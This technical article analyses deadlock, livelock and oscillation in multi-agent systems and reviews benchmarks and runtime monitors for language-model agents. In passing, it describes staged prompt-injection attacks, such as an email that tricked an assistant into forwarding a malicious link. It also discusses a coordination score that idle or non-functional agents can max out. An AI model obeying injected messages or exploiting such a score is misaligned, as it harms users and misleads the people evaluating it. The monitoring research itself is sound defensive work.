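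The spectrum sometimes helps to tell the causes of an oscillation apart. In a simulation by Follum and colleagues, a source that switched on and off 0.2 times a second also produced peaks at odd multiples of that frequency, such as 0.6 and 1.0. A smooth source would not produce these extra peaks. *Detection and Diagnosis of Oscillation in Control Loops* (Thornhill and Hägglund, 1997) also describes patterns in routine data that indicate the cause, but a full diagnosis typically requires taking the controller out of routine operation for a special test. With software agents, the equivalent test is to pause one agent and see whether the oscillation stops.

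Forced and natural oscillations can also combine. In January 2019, a forced oscillation in Florida interacted with one of the eastern grid's natural swings and spread across the whole grid. NERC therefore recommends that operators have real-time tools to distinguish forced oscillations, poorly damped natural ones, and cases where one sets off the other. Detectors in control rooms commonly raise an alarm when the energy in a frequency band stays above a threshold for a set time, which filters out brief disturbances.

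### Recognising a livelock by its repeated states

The joint state of the sidestepping robots is a list of facts rather than a single number like temperature. It includes which side each robot is on, where it is going and which messages are in transit. The monitor can detect repeated lists with a hash function, which turns a list of any length into a short fingerprint. Identical lists always have the same fingerprint, and different ones almost never do. With 64-bit fingerprints, the chance that any two of a million different states share one is about 3 in 100 million.

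At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. If the progress measure has reached a new high, it empties its table of fingerprints.
2. It writes down the joint state in a fixed format, with the agents always in the same order.
3. It computes the fingerprint and adds one to that fingerprint's count in the table.
4. If the count reaches a limit M, it reports a possible livelock.

With M = 3, two robots that alternate between both being on the left and both being on the right, starting on the left, trigger the report at the fifth step, when they are both on the left for the third time. A robot that returns to the same charger every hour does not trigger it, as long as the robot delivers something between visits and the delivery clears the table.

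If the agents follow fixed rules, nothing outside affects them, and the state description includes everything that influences their next move, then the same state always leads to the same next state. A single repeat therefore proves that the loop will continue forever, and if progress was flat throughout the loop, it is a livelock. If the agents make random choices, a repeat is only evidence. For example, two robots that each choose a side at random block each other half the time, so they have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of still being stuck after ten attempts. M should be high enough to allow for such runs of bad luck.

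A running monitor observes only the path the system took, so it usually can't determine whether the loop had an exit, but a search of the design can. In *CIR+CVN* (Zhang and Liu, 2026), a language model writes a simplified model of a concurrent program, and a conventional verifier explores every state this model can reach. If the verifier finds no deadlock or similar fault, it also checks that the program can still reach the outcomes the user named as essential. Zhang and Liu added this check because a repair may remove a fault by removing useful behaviour. For example, if a program sometimes loses a wake-up signal, deleting all the signals prevents the loss, but the threads waiting for them never wake. They tested the method on nine small patterns, and its guarantee covers the simplified model, not the finished code.

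A runtime monitor needs a progress measure because the absence of a known fault does not show that the work is getting done. Messages sent, files changed and hours worked are poor measures because they all rise during a livelock. Some useful work causes temporary setbacks, as when a programmer breaks several tests while restructuring a program. Comparing each value of the measure with the highest so far prevents the monitor from counting the recovery as new progress.

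| | Progress reaches new highs | Progress stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| States repeat | Routine work, such as delivery rounds | Livelock, or harmless waiting |
| States do not repeat | Normal work | Slow work, aimless activity, or a hidden loop |

Agents can also keep entering new states indefinitely without making progress. No fingerprint recurs in that case, so the monitor still needs a deadline by which progress must next increase.

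### Counters that hide a loop and polling that looks like one

If one writing agent keeps changing "colour" to "color" and another keeps changing it back, the text repeats every two edits. But the version number rises with each edit, so a fingerprint that includes it never recurs. Timestamps, message numbers and the length of a log have the same effect, as does the battery level of the sidestepping robots, which falls with each step.

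The monitor should leave out such details before computing the fingerprint but keep whatever determines what the agents will do next. This normally includes the text of the document, the resources each agent holds, its current goal and any undelivered messages. Positions need rounding, because a robot rarely returns to exactly the same millimetre, but if the rounding is too coarse, a robot cleaning a large hall appears to stay in the same state for an hour. Language-model agents may also phrase the same request differently each time, so loop detectors in their frameworks have to allow for this variation.

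Some counters influence an agent's behaviour but also hide loops. For example, an agent may be programmed to give up after five failed attempts. If the monitor includes the attempt counter in the state, every state looks new, but if it leaves the counter out, the second attempt looks like an endless loop. The monitor can leave the counter out and set M above five, so that the agent can give up first.

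Polling causes the opposite problem, a false alarm. An agent that checks every 30 seconds whether a long calculation has finished produces the same joint state 40 times in 20 minutes, and the progress measure stays flat until the result arrives. To avoid this, the monitor can include the calculation's progress in the joint state, such as the number of completed records. It can also distinguish read-only actions from those that change something, because repeated reads are often harmless, while repeated changes that cancel each other out rarely are.

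Polling still needs a time limit, because the calculation may have crashed. Two agents may also be polling each other, each waiting for the other to finish. Both look busy but are deadlocked. If the monitor treats polling as waiting and draws the corresponding arrows in the wait-for graph, it will find the cycle.

### Slower recovery as an early warning

Ideally, the monitor would give a warning before the swings start to grow. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied systems that recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a phenomenon called critical slowing down. Because disturbances usually overlap, researchers often look for it indirectly, in rising variance or rising autocorrelation between successive readings.

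The model with delayed readings shows how well this works for agents that overcorrect. With a small random disturbance at every step, agents with a gain of 0.15 each give these values:

| Agents | Steps until a disturbance shrinks to a tenth | Variance (disturbance = 1) | Autocorrelation at one step | Damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4.2 | 0.87 | No swing |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.77 | 82% |
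| 4 | 9 | 2.6 | 0.63 | 28% |
| 5 | 16 | 3.4 | 0.57 | 15% |
| 6 | 44 | 7.3 | 0.53 | 5% |

Recovery slows sharply before the seventh agent makes the system unstable. The variance gives little warning until the sixth agent arrives, and the one-step autocorrelation, which equals 1/(1 + k), falls as the danger increases. A monitor that waits for the autocorrelation to rise will miss this kind of instability.

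Slow recovery can also mean that the agents correct too little. A single agent with a gain of 0.05 takes about 42 steps to reduce a disturbance to a tenth of its size, almost as long as the six agents on the verge of instability. A monitor that measured only recovery time might recommend lower gains for both, although the single agent needs a higher one. The damping ratio distinguishes the two cases because it falls steadily as agents join. Grid engineers already estimate it from small random changes in demand, which gives them a more specific early warning than the general indicators do.

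All of these warnings depend on the system approaching instability gradually. If a software update doubles every agent's gain at once, four agents go from k = 0.6 to k = 1.2 without any period of slow recovery. A very large disturbance can also push a system into a harmful cycle that small disturbances would never have set off. Slow recovery doesn't predict deadlock either, because a deadlock typically forms when one last request completes a circle of agents waiting on one another.

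Changes in the disturbances can cause false alarms. Larger customer orders raise the variance and a slow trend in demand raises the autocorrelation, even when the agents' stability is unchanged. If the system can tolerate a small test disturbance, the monitor can reduce both errors by applying one of known size and timing the recovery. Before updating the system or adding agents, it is safer to add up the gains and measure the delay than to wait for a warning.

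## Language-model agents: how often they get stuck and how monitors notice

Most of the methods so far come from databases, robotics and process control, where a monitor can read a lock, a position or a temperature directly. Language-model agents communicate in ordinary sentences and choose their own next steps, so a monitor often has to infer whether an agent is waiting, working or repeating itself. Experiments from 2026 give a first idea of how often these agents get stuck, but the rates depend heavily on what the experimenters count as stuck.

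### Language models as dining philosophers

*DPBench* turns the dining philosophers problem into a test for language models. Every philosopher is a separate copy of the same model. At each step it sees who holds the two forks beside it, then takes the left fork, takes the right fork, puts down whatever it holds, or waits. A philosopher that holds both forks at the end of a step eats, then releases them automatically. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. In one version all the philosophers choose at the same time, and in the other they take turns, so each can react to the one before. The standard prompt contains a warning about deadlock and a request for many meals, fairly shared, but no strategy.

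With five philosophers and no messages between them, the deadlock rates were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Player | Episodes per version | All at once | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
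| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

The random player had the lowest rate when all players acted at once, probably because it sometimes puts down a fork at random, which breaks the symmetry. The intervals are too wide to rank the language models confidently, and GPT-5.2's interval overlaps the random player's.

The deadlock test is also rather broad. It flags a deadlock as soon as a step ends with every fork taken and no philosopher holding two, even though a philosopher could still free the group by putting its fork down at the next step. Grok's figures suggest that a flagged episode was often far from a total failure. When its philosophers acted simultaneously, 70% of episodes counted as deadlocked, yet the groups averaged about 13 meals per episode. The best result for five philosophers anywhere in the benchmark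 was 22 meals. If Grok's successful episodes did no better than that, its deadlocked ones averaged at least about nine.

*DPBench* can also count an episode as deadlocked when time runs out. It describes this rule in two ways, as failing to reach a target number of meals and as making no progress. The second description fits the results better, because when Gemini's five philosophers took turns, they ate fewer than two meals in total per episode, yet none of those episodes counted as deadlocked.

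The time limit explains most of Claude's 60% deadlock rate in turn-taking play. About 36% of Claude's actions in deadlocked episodes were waits, compared with 11% of Gemini's in successful episodes. Claude's philosophers alternated between waiting and reaching for forks without effect until time ran out. *DPBench* attributes this to a habit of waiting rather than a circular wait. The two may overlap, because none of these philosophers put a fork down, and one that keeps its own fork while reaching for a neighbour's is waiting for that neighbour. An engineer would still want to separate them, because encouraging the agents to act might cure a habit of waiting, but a circular wait continues until one of them gives up a fork.

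### What got Gemini unstuck

The experimenters then tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest deadlock rate, and varied its prompt, its messages and the group size. All philosophers acted at once in these runs. The meal counts below are averages per 30-step episode, calculated from the reported meals per step.

| Condition | Deadlock rate | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no messages | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 4.4 |
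| Prompt with the rules but no goal | 100% (83.9–100) | 0 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 4.2 |
| Three rounds | 0% (0–16.1) | 16.7 |
| Five rounds | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 16.0 |
| Memory of the last five steps, no messages | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) | 8.2 |
| Prompt to predict what the neighbours will do | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 17.6 |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% (0–16.1) | 8.3 |
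| Prompt with a fixed order for taking forks | 0% (0–16.1) | 22.0 |
| Ten philosophers, standard prompt | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 33.3 |

A single round of messages did not help. All five philosophers announce their plans at the same time and then act, so none of them can respond to a clash. Over three rounds, they can read each other's plans and revise their own. This takes four to five times as many model calls, whereas a better prompt adds almost no computation.

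Under the fixed order, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. Like the numbered chopsticks described earlier, this prevents a full circle of philosophers waiting for each other. Every run with this rule produced exactly 22 meals. Preventing deadlock does not prevent starvation, though, and this rule also produced the least even distribution of meals in the benchmark.

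The effect of group size is harder to explain. *DPBench* argues that a larger table has many more possible states, so deadlock is less likely. But suppose deadlock forms when all the philosophers reach to the same side, and each does so independently with the same probability. A deadlock rate of 90% with five philosophers would then imply 0.9² = 81% with ten, not the reported 10%. Something else must have changed, and because the prompt states the number of philosophers, the larger number may have changed how the model played.

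Most of these variations were tried only on Gemini, with 20 runs each, so a measured 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The difference between 90% and 0% is still far too large to be chance. A language model's deadlock rate therefore means little without the prompt and message rules that produced it.

### Newer models, and a score that rewards doing nothing

In June 2026 the two researchers behind the benchmark published a second experiment on newer models. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, had the philosophers take one turn each per round, in random order, for five rounds. Eating was now a separate action. An episode counted as deadlocked only if every philosopher held exactly one fork and was waiting for the other, so running out of time no longer counted. Each model played 30 episodes with five philosophers:

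| Model | Deadlock rate | Meals per episode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.866 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B after extra training | 90% | 0.2 | 0.092 |

These rates don't show whether newer models are better at avoiding deadlock. GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when taking turns in the first benchmark, while GPT-5.4 deadlocked in 53% of these episodes, but the order of play, the actions and the length of the game all differed. With only 30 episodes, the interval around GPT-5.4's rate is also wide, from about 36% to 70%. AI companies have released newer models since.

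The score is more instructive than the ranking. Hasan and BusiReddyGari calculated it as

r = D + 0.5 · q − 0.3 · v − 0.1 · w,

where D is 1 if no deadlock occurred and 0 otherwise, q is the number of meals divided by the number of turns, v is the variance of the meals across philosophers, and w is the share of actions in which a philosopher merely chose to think. A group that avoids deadlock and never eats scores 1 if nobody spends an action on thinking. Mistral's philosophers ate nothing in 30 episodes and came close to the top of the table. In a smaller experiment, another model produced no commands that the software could read, and it received a perfect score under all nine conditions.

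The first meal lowers the score. With five philosophers and five rounds, one meal raises q by 1/25, which adds 0.02, but it also raises the variance from 0 to 0.16, which subtracts 0.048. A monitor that reports only the absence of deadlock misses the same problem.

This also matters for training, because developers can use such a score as a target. The last row of the table shows a model that the researchers trained with this score. Its score did not improve significantly, and it deadlocked slightly more and ate less. This was a single training run, so it does not establish that the flawed score caused the decline.

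The experiment also offers some evidence that larger groups deadlock less often. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.45 with five philosophers to 0.67 with ten and 0.97 with fifteen. The bonus for avoiding deadlock makes up most of the score, so deadlocks must have become much rarer.

### Loops without an effective limit

Agent software can get stuck by failing to stop, as well as by deadlocking like the dining philosophers. A typical agent runs in a loop. The program calls the language model, carries out the tool call the model requests, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Usually the loop runs until the model indicates that the job is done. If it never does, and no limit applies, the loop continues and the owner keeps paying for it.

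Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for loops of this kind. Their tool, IAL-Scan, examines the code without running it:

1. It translates code written for eight different agent frameworks into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits.
2. It draws a graph of which step can trigger which, and looks for cycles.
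3. It keeps a cycle only if the cycle repeats something costly, such as a model call, or keeps adding data, and no effective limit covers it.
4. A language model discards unconvincing cases, and people check the rest.

The third step left 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The other six were false alarms because the tool did not recognise a working limit, for example one placed outside the loop.

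One confirmed case was in an assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for other developers. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added a request for a real answer to the conversation and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. Each attempt made the conversation longer and the next call more expensive.

Only 14 of the 68 cases were multi-agent conversations with no turn limit. The others included retries after errors, repeated tool calls and workflows that led back to their start. A limit may also be in the wrong place. A ten-turn limit on a worker doesn't stop a supervising agent from restarting it repeatedly.

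The affected projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but this is a poor estimate of how often agents loop. The true share of faulty projects is higher because the tool misses some cases. Hou and colleagues found seven more by checking the alarms of two other methods, and they deliberately left out loops that are visible only in the meaning of what agents write. But a confirmed case means only that the code could run forever, not that anyone has seen it do so. The survey is most useful as a checklist for developers, who can remove such loops before a monitor has to detect them.

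### Undeclared waits and reworded requests

A monitor has to detect waiting from the running agents' messages and tool calls. In the philosophers' game, waiting is an action that the monitor can count, but ordinary agent software rarely has such an action. Suppose a programming agent writes that it will continue after the review, and a reviewing agent writes that it will start once the program is finished. Both then keep polling their inboxes, and neither has registered a claim on anything. SyncPlan, the game-playing system described earlier, avoids this problem by having the model write each wait as an explicit condition, but in most systems the wait appears only in the text the agents write.

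Inferring waits from agents' messages introduces errors, because agents don't always do what they say they will. With three rounds of messages, Gemini's philosophers in *DPBench* carried out their stated intention 76.2% of the time. If statements about waiting are equally reliable and errors are independent, the chance that all three arrows in a cycle of three agents are correct is 0.762³, or 44%. The monitor could also draw an arrow for every unanswered request, but the agent that sent the request may have moved on to other work. It is safer to ask each agent what it needs to continue before acting on a cycle.

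Rewording causes similar trouble for detecting repetition. Compare these three requests:

- A: Please send me the final budget figures.
- B: Could you share the finished numbers for the budget?
- C: Please send me the final travel figures.

A and B ask for the same thing, and C asks for something else. A simple measure of overlap between two texts is the number of different words they share, divided by the number of different words in both together:

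J = |W₁ ∩ W₂| / |W₁ ∪ W₂|.

A and B share only "the" and "budget" out of 13 words, so J = 0.15. A and C share six out of eight, so J = 0.75. A monitor that relies on this measure would miss the repeated request and report the new one as a repetition. The state fingerprints described earlier also treat A and B as different. Software that compares meanings would do better on A and B, but it might also rate A and C as similar, since both are requests for figures. If the agents' work has effects outside the conversation, such as changed files or passed tests, the monitor can fingerprint those instead of the wording.

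### Step limits and fixed patterns

The most common safeguard avoids these difficulties by stopping an agent after a set number of steps, turns or tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), regardless of content. Most of the frameworks in the survey by Hou and colleagues offer such limits, but developers sometimes leave them out or disable them.

Khan and Khan (2026) report in *The Cognitive Companion* that LangGraph, a widely used framework, has a default limit of 25 steps. Their figure comes from 2024 documentation, and defaults change between versions, so developers should check the current value or, better, set their own. They also describe AutoGen, another framework, which lets developers combine message and token limits with simple text patterns that end a conversation.

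A step limit adds almost no overhead and doesn't require a theory of why agents get stuck, but it treats a loop and a long job the same way. With a limit of 25, an agent that alternates between two useless actions can go through both 12 times before the limit stops it, while a healthy agent that needs 40 steps never finishes. If one agent can call another 25 times, and the second can take 25 steps per call, the second agent can take 625 steps without either agent exceeding its limit. A single limit shared across the whole job prevents this. A step limit also can't end a deadlock in which the agents have stopped taking steps, so the system also needs a timer.

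A more specific approach is to look for known patterns of getting stuck. According to Khan and Khan, OpenHands, a platform for programming agents, has a detector that uses fixed rules to recognise five such patterns. A rule might fire, for example, when an agent has issued the same command several times and received the same error each time. This kind of detection can stop a loop well before the step limit and needs no extra model calls. The repetition must be nearly literal, so the method suits commands and error messages better than conversation. Khan and Khan report no accuracy figures for the OpenHands detector.

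### Judging whether a single agent is going in circles

Khan and Khan built two monitors for a single agent to detect repetition in meaning as well as in wording, and tested them mainly with Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. The first monitor calls the agent's own model after every second step. The model classifies the last three steps as on track, looping, drifting or stuck, and if necessary the monitor adds advice to the agent's next prompt. These checks took about 11% of the running time.

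The second monitor reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. A simple classifier turns them into a probability that the reasoning has degraded, and the monitor intervenes when that probability exceeds 0.55. The monitor adds no measurable running time because the model computes these numbers anyway.

In an initial test on the liar paradox, a puzzle with no agreed solution, the first monitor reduced the average word overlap between consecutive steps from 0.37 to 0.18. In a larger test with six tasks, its average effect on overlap was practically zero. The second monitor reduced overlap in that larger test by 0.65 standard deviations on average, although the effect varied widely from task to task. Lower overlap is weak evidence of progress, because an agent may have put the same thought into new words.

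Khan and Khan conclude that such monitors help on loop-prone tasks and may do harm on structured tasks, which have a clear end product. Their per-task results don't support this for the first monitor. It changed quality by +0.71 and −0.82 on the two loop-prone tasks and by −0.82 and +0.77 on the two structured ones, so both averages are close to zero. Their summary table gives +0.37 and −0.29, which doesn't match these values. Each task had only three runs per condition, and the model graded its own work.

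Another weakness of the second monitor is that its classifier was trained on labels from the first, so it learned to imitate that monitor's judgement, including its mistakes. In the best training run, it had 35 examples, ten of them degraded, and it scored a degraded step above a healthy one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Khan and Khan call their work a feasibility study, and that seems right. Reading activations is attractive because it takes so little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer their models commercially over the internet don't normally provide. It also shows the state of only one agent at a time, so it may miss a deadlock in which each agent is reasoning well.

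### Monitors for the whole group

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents agents' interactions as a graph, in which the nodes are agents and tools and the arrows are messages and tool calls. Before the system starts, a language model proposes which paths through the graph are normal and which would indicate an attack, and security experts correct the list. While the system runs, the monitor compares the actual paths with this list and uses other language models to check the content of individual messages.

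An interaction graph resembles a wait-for graph, but a cycle in it doesn't necessarily mean deadlock. An arrow from A to B means that A sent B something, whether or not A is waiting for a reply. If agents pass a document around in a circle, the graph therefore contains a cycle even when everything works. To detect deadlock, the monitor would have to record which messages require an answer and remove the arrow once the answer arrives.

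He and colleagues tested the monitor on an email assistant with three agents and on the general-purpose system Magentic-One. It detected the attacks they staged, such as an email that tricked the assistant into forwarding a malicious link. They mention an unnoticed loop as an example of a multi-agent failure, but they did not test one. They report no false-alarm rate and no measurement of the monitor's overhead, so the tests show only that the approach can work.

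The best-measured monitor of this group is LumiMAS, which Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues described in a paper at the 2026 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. It records how long each agent takes, how many tokens and tools it uses, and what the language model writes. A neural network trained on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application learns to compress and reconstruct these records. It reconstructs unusual runs poorly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

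In tests, LumiMAS monitored multi-agent applications. Half of the runs were healthy, and the rest contained deliberately introduced faults, such as false information or malicious instructions. On average, LumiMAS classified 75% of the runs correctly and raised a false alarm in 27% of the healthy ones. It took 0.06 seconds to reach a decision, while the fastest monitors that used a language model to classify runs took more than eight seconds.

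These averages cover very different kinds of fault. LumiMAS did worst when someone had planted false information in the agents' database, classifying only 48% of those runs correctly. It did best on an attack close to a livelock, in which a website led an agent from one misleading link to another. It classified 94% of those runs correctly, with false alarms in 6% of the healthy ones. Runaway activity changes durations and token counts, so it is easier to detect than false information. In the same misleading-link test, a language model acting as judge wrongly flagged 87% of the healthy runs.

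Even a 6% false-alarm rate is high when failures are rare. If ten runs in 1,000 get stuck, a monitor with these error rates catches about nine of them but also flags about 59 healthy runs, so only about one alarm in seven is real. Solomon and colleagues add a second stage, in which a language model examines each alarm, and this removed about 60% of the false alarms on average. The remaining alarms are accurate enough for deciding which runs a person should look at, but using them to stop agents automatically would be risky.

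LumiMAS might also miss a true deadlock, because it builds its record from completed agent runs, with features such as total duration. An agent that waits forever may never complete a run, so the monitor would need to check unfinished runs against a time limit.

| Monitor | What it reads | When it reacts | Cost | Measured accuracy | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step or token limit | A counter | At the limit | Almost none | No figures | No comparable test |
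| OpenHands' detector | Recent actions and results | At one of five patterns | No extra model calls | No figures | No comparable test |
| First monitor of Khan and Khan | The last three steps | When a model judges the agent to be off track | About 11% of running time | No average effect on repetition in six tasks | Single agent |
| Second monitor of Khan and Khan | Internal activations | When a classifier exceeds 0.55 | No measurable time | 84% of pairs ranked correctly, from 35 examples | Single agent |
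| SentinelAgent, by He and colleagues | Messages and tool calls | At a known attack path or suspicious content | Not measured | Detected the staged attacks, no error rates | Attacks on groups |
| LumiMAS, by Solomon and colleagues | Durations, token counts and text | When a run differs from normal ones | 0.06 seconds per decision, plus training | 75% correct, 27% false alarms | Faults introduced into groups |

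None of these tests measured how well a monitor detects agents that are waiting for each other or undoing each other's work. SentinelAgent and LumiMAS were tested on groups of agents, but the faults came from outside the group or from a single model's errors. The public logs of *DPBench* could support a better test, because they record every action and message along with the true state of the table at each step. Researchers could give a monitor only the messages and actions, then use the table states to count its missed deadlocks and false alarms.

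## Breaking a deadlock

Once a monitor finds a deadlock, one of the agents in it has to give something up. In the hospital example, Ada has a trolley and is waiting for the lift, Ben has the lift and is waiting for the loading bay, and Cleo is in the bay and needs both trolleys. The monitor can abort a robot's job, take a resource from it, return it to an earlier state, put the robots in an order, or have them replan together.

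### Five ways out

The bluntest method is to abort an agent's job. The monitor ends Ada's job and Ada puts its trolley back. Once Dan returns the other trolley, Cleo can load, Ben gets the bay, and the lift becomes free. Aborting is safe if the agent can stop without leaving anything half done, and if stopping frees what it held. An operating system can release the locks of a program it has killed, but a robot in a lift still occupies it after the monitor cancels its job, so aborting Ben's job would free the lift only if Ben had somewhere to drive to.

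The monitor can also let Ada's job continue and take only the trolley. This works well for resources whose state a program can save and restore, such as a processor, and badly for a half-loaded trolley or a half-edited file. The old holder also has to learn that it has lost the resource. If it is cut off from the network at the time, it may go on writing to a file after the next agent has started. A common safeguard is to number the grants, so that the file server can reject any write with an outdated number.

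A rollback returns an agent to a checkpoint, a copy of its state saved before it acquired the contested resource. It usually loses less work than an abort, but it can conflict with messages the agent sent after the checkpoint. Suppose Ada told Dan after the checkpoint that clean linen was on its way, and Dan planned around that. After the rollback, Dan has received a message that Ada's restored state shows as never sent, the same inconsistency that a correct snapshot rules out. Dan then has to roll back too, and so does every agent Dan has written to since receiving the message. Engineers call this the domino effect. Restoring the whole group from one consistent snapshot avoids it, but agents outside the deadlock also lose work.

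Imposing an order means deciding who goes first while the others make room. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes such a rule for robots that work near people. When the forces steering the robots nearly cancel and they stall, one robot gets priority. It heads straight for its goal and stops avoiding the other robots, though it still avoids people. The others suspend their own tasks and only keep out of the way. If several robots qualify, a random draw decides, with

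P(i) = e^(−α·cᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−α·cⱼ),

where cᵢ counts how often robot i has already had priority and α is a positive constant. With α = 1, three robots that have had priority zero, one and two times have chances of 67%, 24% and 9%. The weak point is that the others must be able to move. A robot with a dead motor could be hit, and priority for Ada is worthless as long as Ben has no way out of the lift.

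Replanning as a group can preserve all the work done so far, if a workable plan exists. Earlier path-planning methods often move a stuck robot at random or compute a new path for it alone. *PC2P* (2026) argues that this ignores the real cause, poor coordination in tight spaces. It identifies the deadlocked group, maps the area around it and guides the members out together, after which they return to their learned behaviour. The members also have to stick to the new plan for a while to prevent oscillation. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) keeps the selected robots in the joint procedure for a fixed number of steps, and a robot switches to its new path only if that path is valid. The main danger is disrupting plans that were working, as SyncPlan's poor results with replanning at fixed intervals showed.

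### Choosing the victim

To abort or roll back an agent, the monitor needs a rule for choosing the victim. The usual criteria are how much work the agent would lose, how many cycles its removal would break, and how old its job is.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose B and C each hold a file that A needs, and both are waiting for a file that A holds, which makes two cycles. Aborting A would lose 8 minutes of work, aborting B 5, and aborting C 4. A monitor that always aborts the agent with the least work to lose aborts C, finds that the other cycle is still there, and aborts B as well. This loses 9 minutes of work, one more than aborting A. With many overlapping cycles, finding the set of victims that loses the least work is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in every case, so monitors normally use an approximate answer.

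Always choosing the victim that has done the least work can also starve it, because a job that has just restarted is likely to have done the least work again at the next deadlock. For example, a ten-minute job that deadlocks six minutes into every run, each time with jobs that have done 30 minutes of work, would never finish, although the group's total progress would look fine. One repair is to add, say, five minutes to a job's total for each time it has been aborted. The ten-minute job's total would then rise from 6 to 11, 16, 21, 26 and finally 31, so the monitor would pick another victim at the sixth deadlock.

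### Letting age decide

In 1978 Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis published two database rules that rely only on the age of each job. A job gets a timestamp when it first starts and keeps it through every restart.

| Situation | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
|---|---|---|
| An older job requests what a younger one holds | The older job waits | The younger job aborts and gives it up |
| A younger job requests what an older one holds | The younger job aborts | The younger job waits |

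In the wait-for graph, every arrow runs from an older job to a younger one under wait-die, and from a younger job to an older one under wound-wait. A cycle would require some job to be older than itself, so no deadlock can form. Starvation is also impossible, provided that a job with everything it needs eventually finishes and that a freed resource goes to the oldest job waiting for it. Only a limited number of jobs are older than any given job. Once those finish, that job is the oldest, and neither rule aborts the oldest job.

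Suppose Ada started before Ben, and Ben before Cleo. Under wait-die, Ada waits for Ben and Ben waits for Cleo. Cleo is requesting a trolley held by Ada, which started earlier, so Cleo has to leave the bay and try again later. Under wound-wait, Ada's request for the lift forces Ben out of it.

However, both rules abort jobs even when there is no deadlock, because they act on every wait that goes against the age order they allow. A monitor that can detect cycles could instead wait until it finds one and then abort the youngest job in it, as long as restarted jobs keep their original timestamps.

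Wait-die seems to suit robots and tool-using agents better than wound-wait. It aborts an agent only when the agent requests a resource, which the designer can prepare for, but wound-wait may interrupt the resource's holder halfway through an action. However, a young agent under wait-die may abort many times while an older one keeps the resource, whereas under wound-wait it would abort once and then wait.

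### What a rollback cannot undo

A database transaction can usually be rolled back safely because nothing outside it relies on its changes until it is complete. But if an agent has already paid a supplier or sent an email, the monitor cannot undo that action. Rolling back the agent may even cause it to pay again, because its restored state contains no record of the payment. To prevent this, the agent can attach a unique number to each payment so that the payment service can reject duplicates. The log of these numbers has to be kept outside the checkpoint.

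The remaining option is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. Garcia-Molina and Salem worked out this idea for long database jobs in 1987. They split a job into a series of steps called a saga and paired the steps with compensations. If the job fails, the compensations for the completed steps run in reverse order.

| Action | Compensation | What it restores | What it does not restore |
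|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving a meeting room | Cancelling | The free slot | Bookings that others made elsewhere in the meantime |
| Paying a supplier | Refund | The balance, if the supplier agrees | Fees, and the use of the money until then |
| Sending an email | Correction | Accurate information | The recipient's privacy from a leaked detail, or decisions already made |
| Deleting the only copy of a file | None | Nothing | The file |

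Compensations can also fail. A refund request may time out after the supplier has processed it, so the request must be safe to repeat. A compensation may also need a resource that another agent holds, and so become part of a new deadlock.

The best protection is for each agent to acquire all the shared resources it needs before its first irreversible action, so that any deadlock it enters while acquiring them is still safe to roll back. If an agent has already taken an irreversible action, the monitor should look for another victim.

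### When both agents recover in the same way

If both robots in the corridor back up after ten seconds and try again, they meet again, and the deadlock becomes a livelock. A 30-second timeout would not detect the livelock because no single wait lasts that long.

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two robots that start midway between two charging bays and must each choose a bay without knowing the other's choice. The paper argues that identical robots will make identical decisions whatever strategy they adopt, so they can never split up. This is true if the robots follow fixed rules, but if each tosses its own coin, they can choose different bays.

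A monitor can also cause such a loop by itself. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a "resolution loop", in which reversing an arrow in the wait-for graph resolves one deadlock but creates another, and resolving the second brings back the first. The monitor should therefore record its interventions and try something else if the same deadlock returns.

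Random retry is the standard way to break the symmetry. Let two agents each pick one of four time slots for their next attempt. They collide if they pick the same slot, which happens with probability

4 · (1/4)² = 1/4.

The probability of three collisions in a row is (1/4)³ = 1/64, or about 1.6%. On average, the agents need 1.33 attempts.

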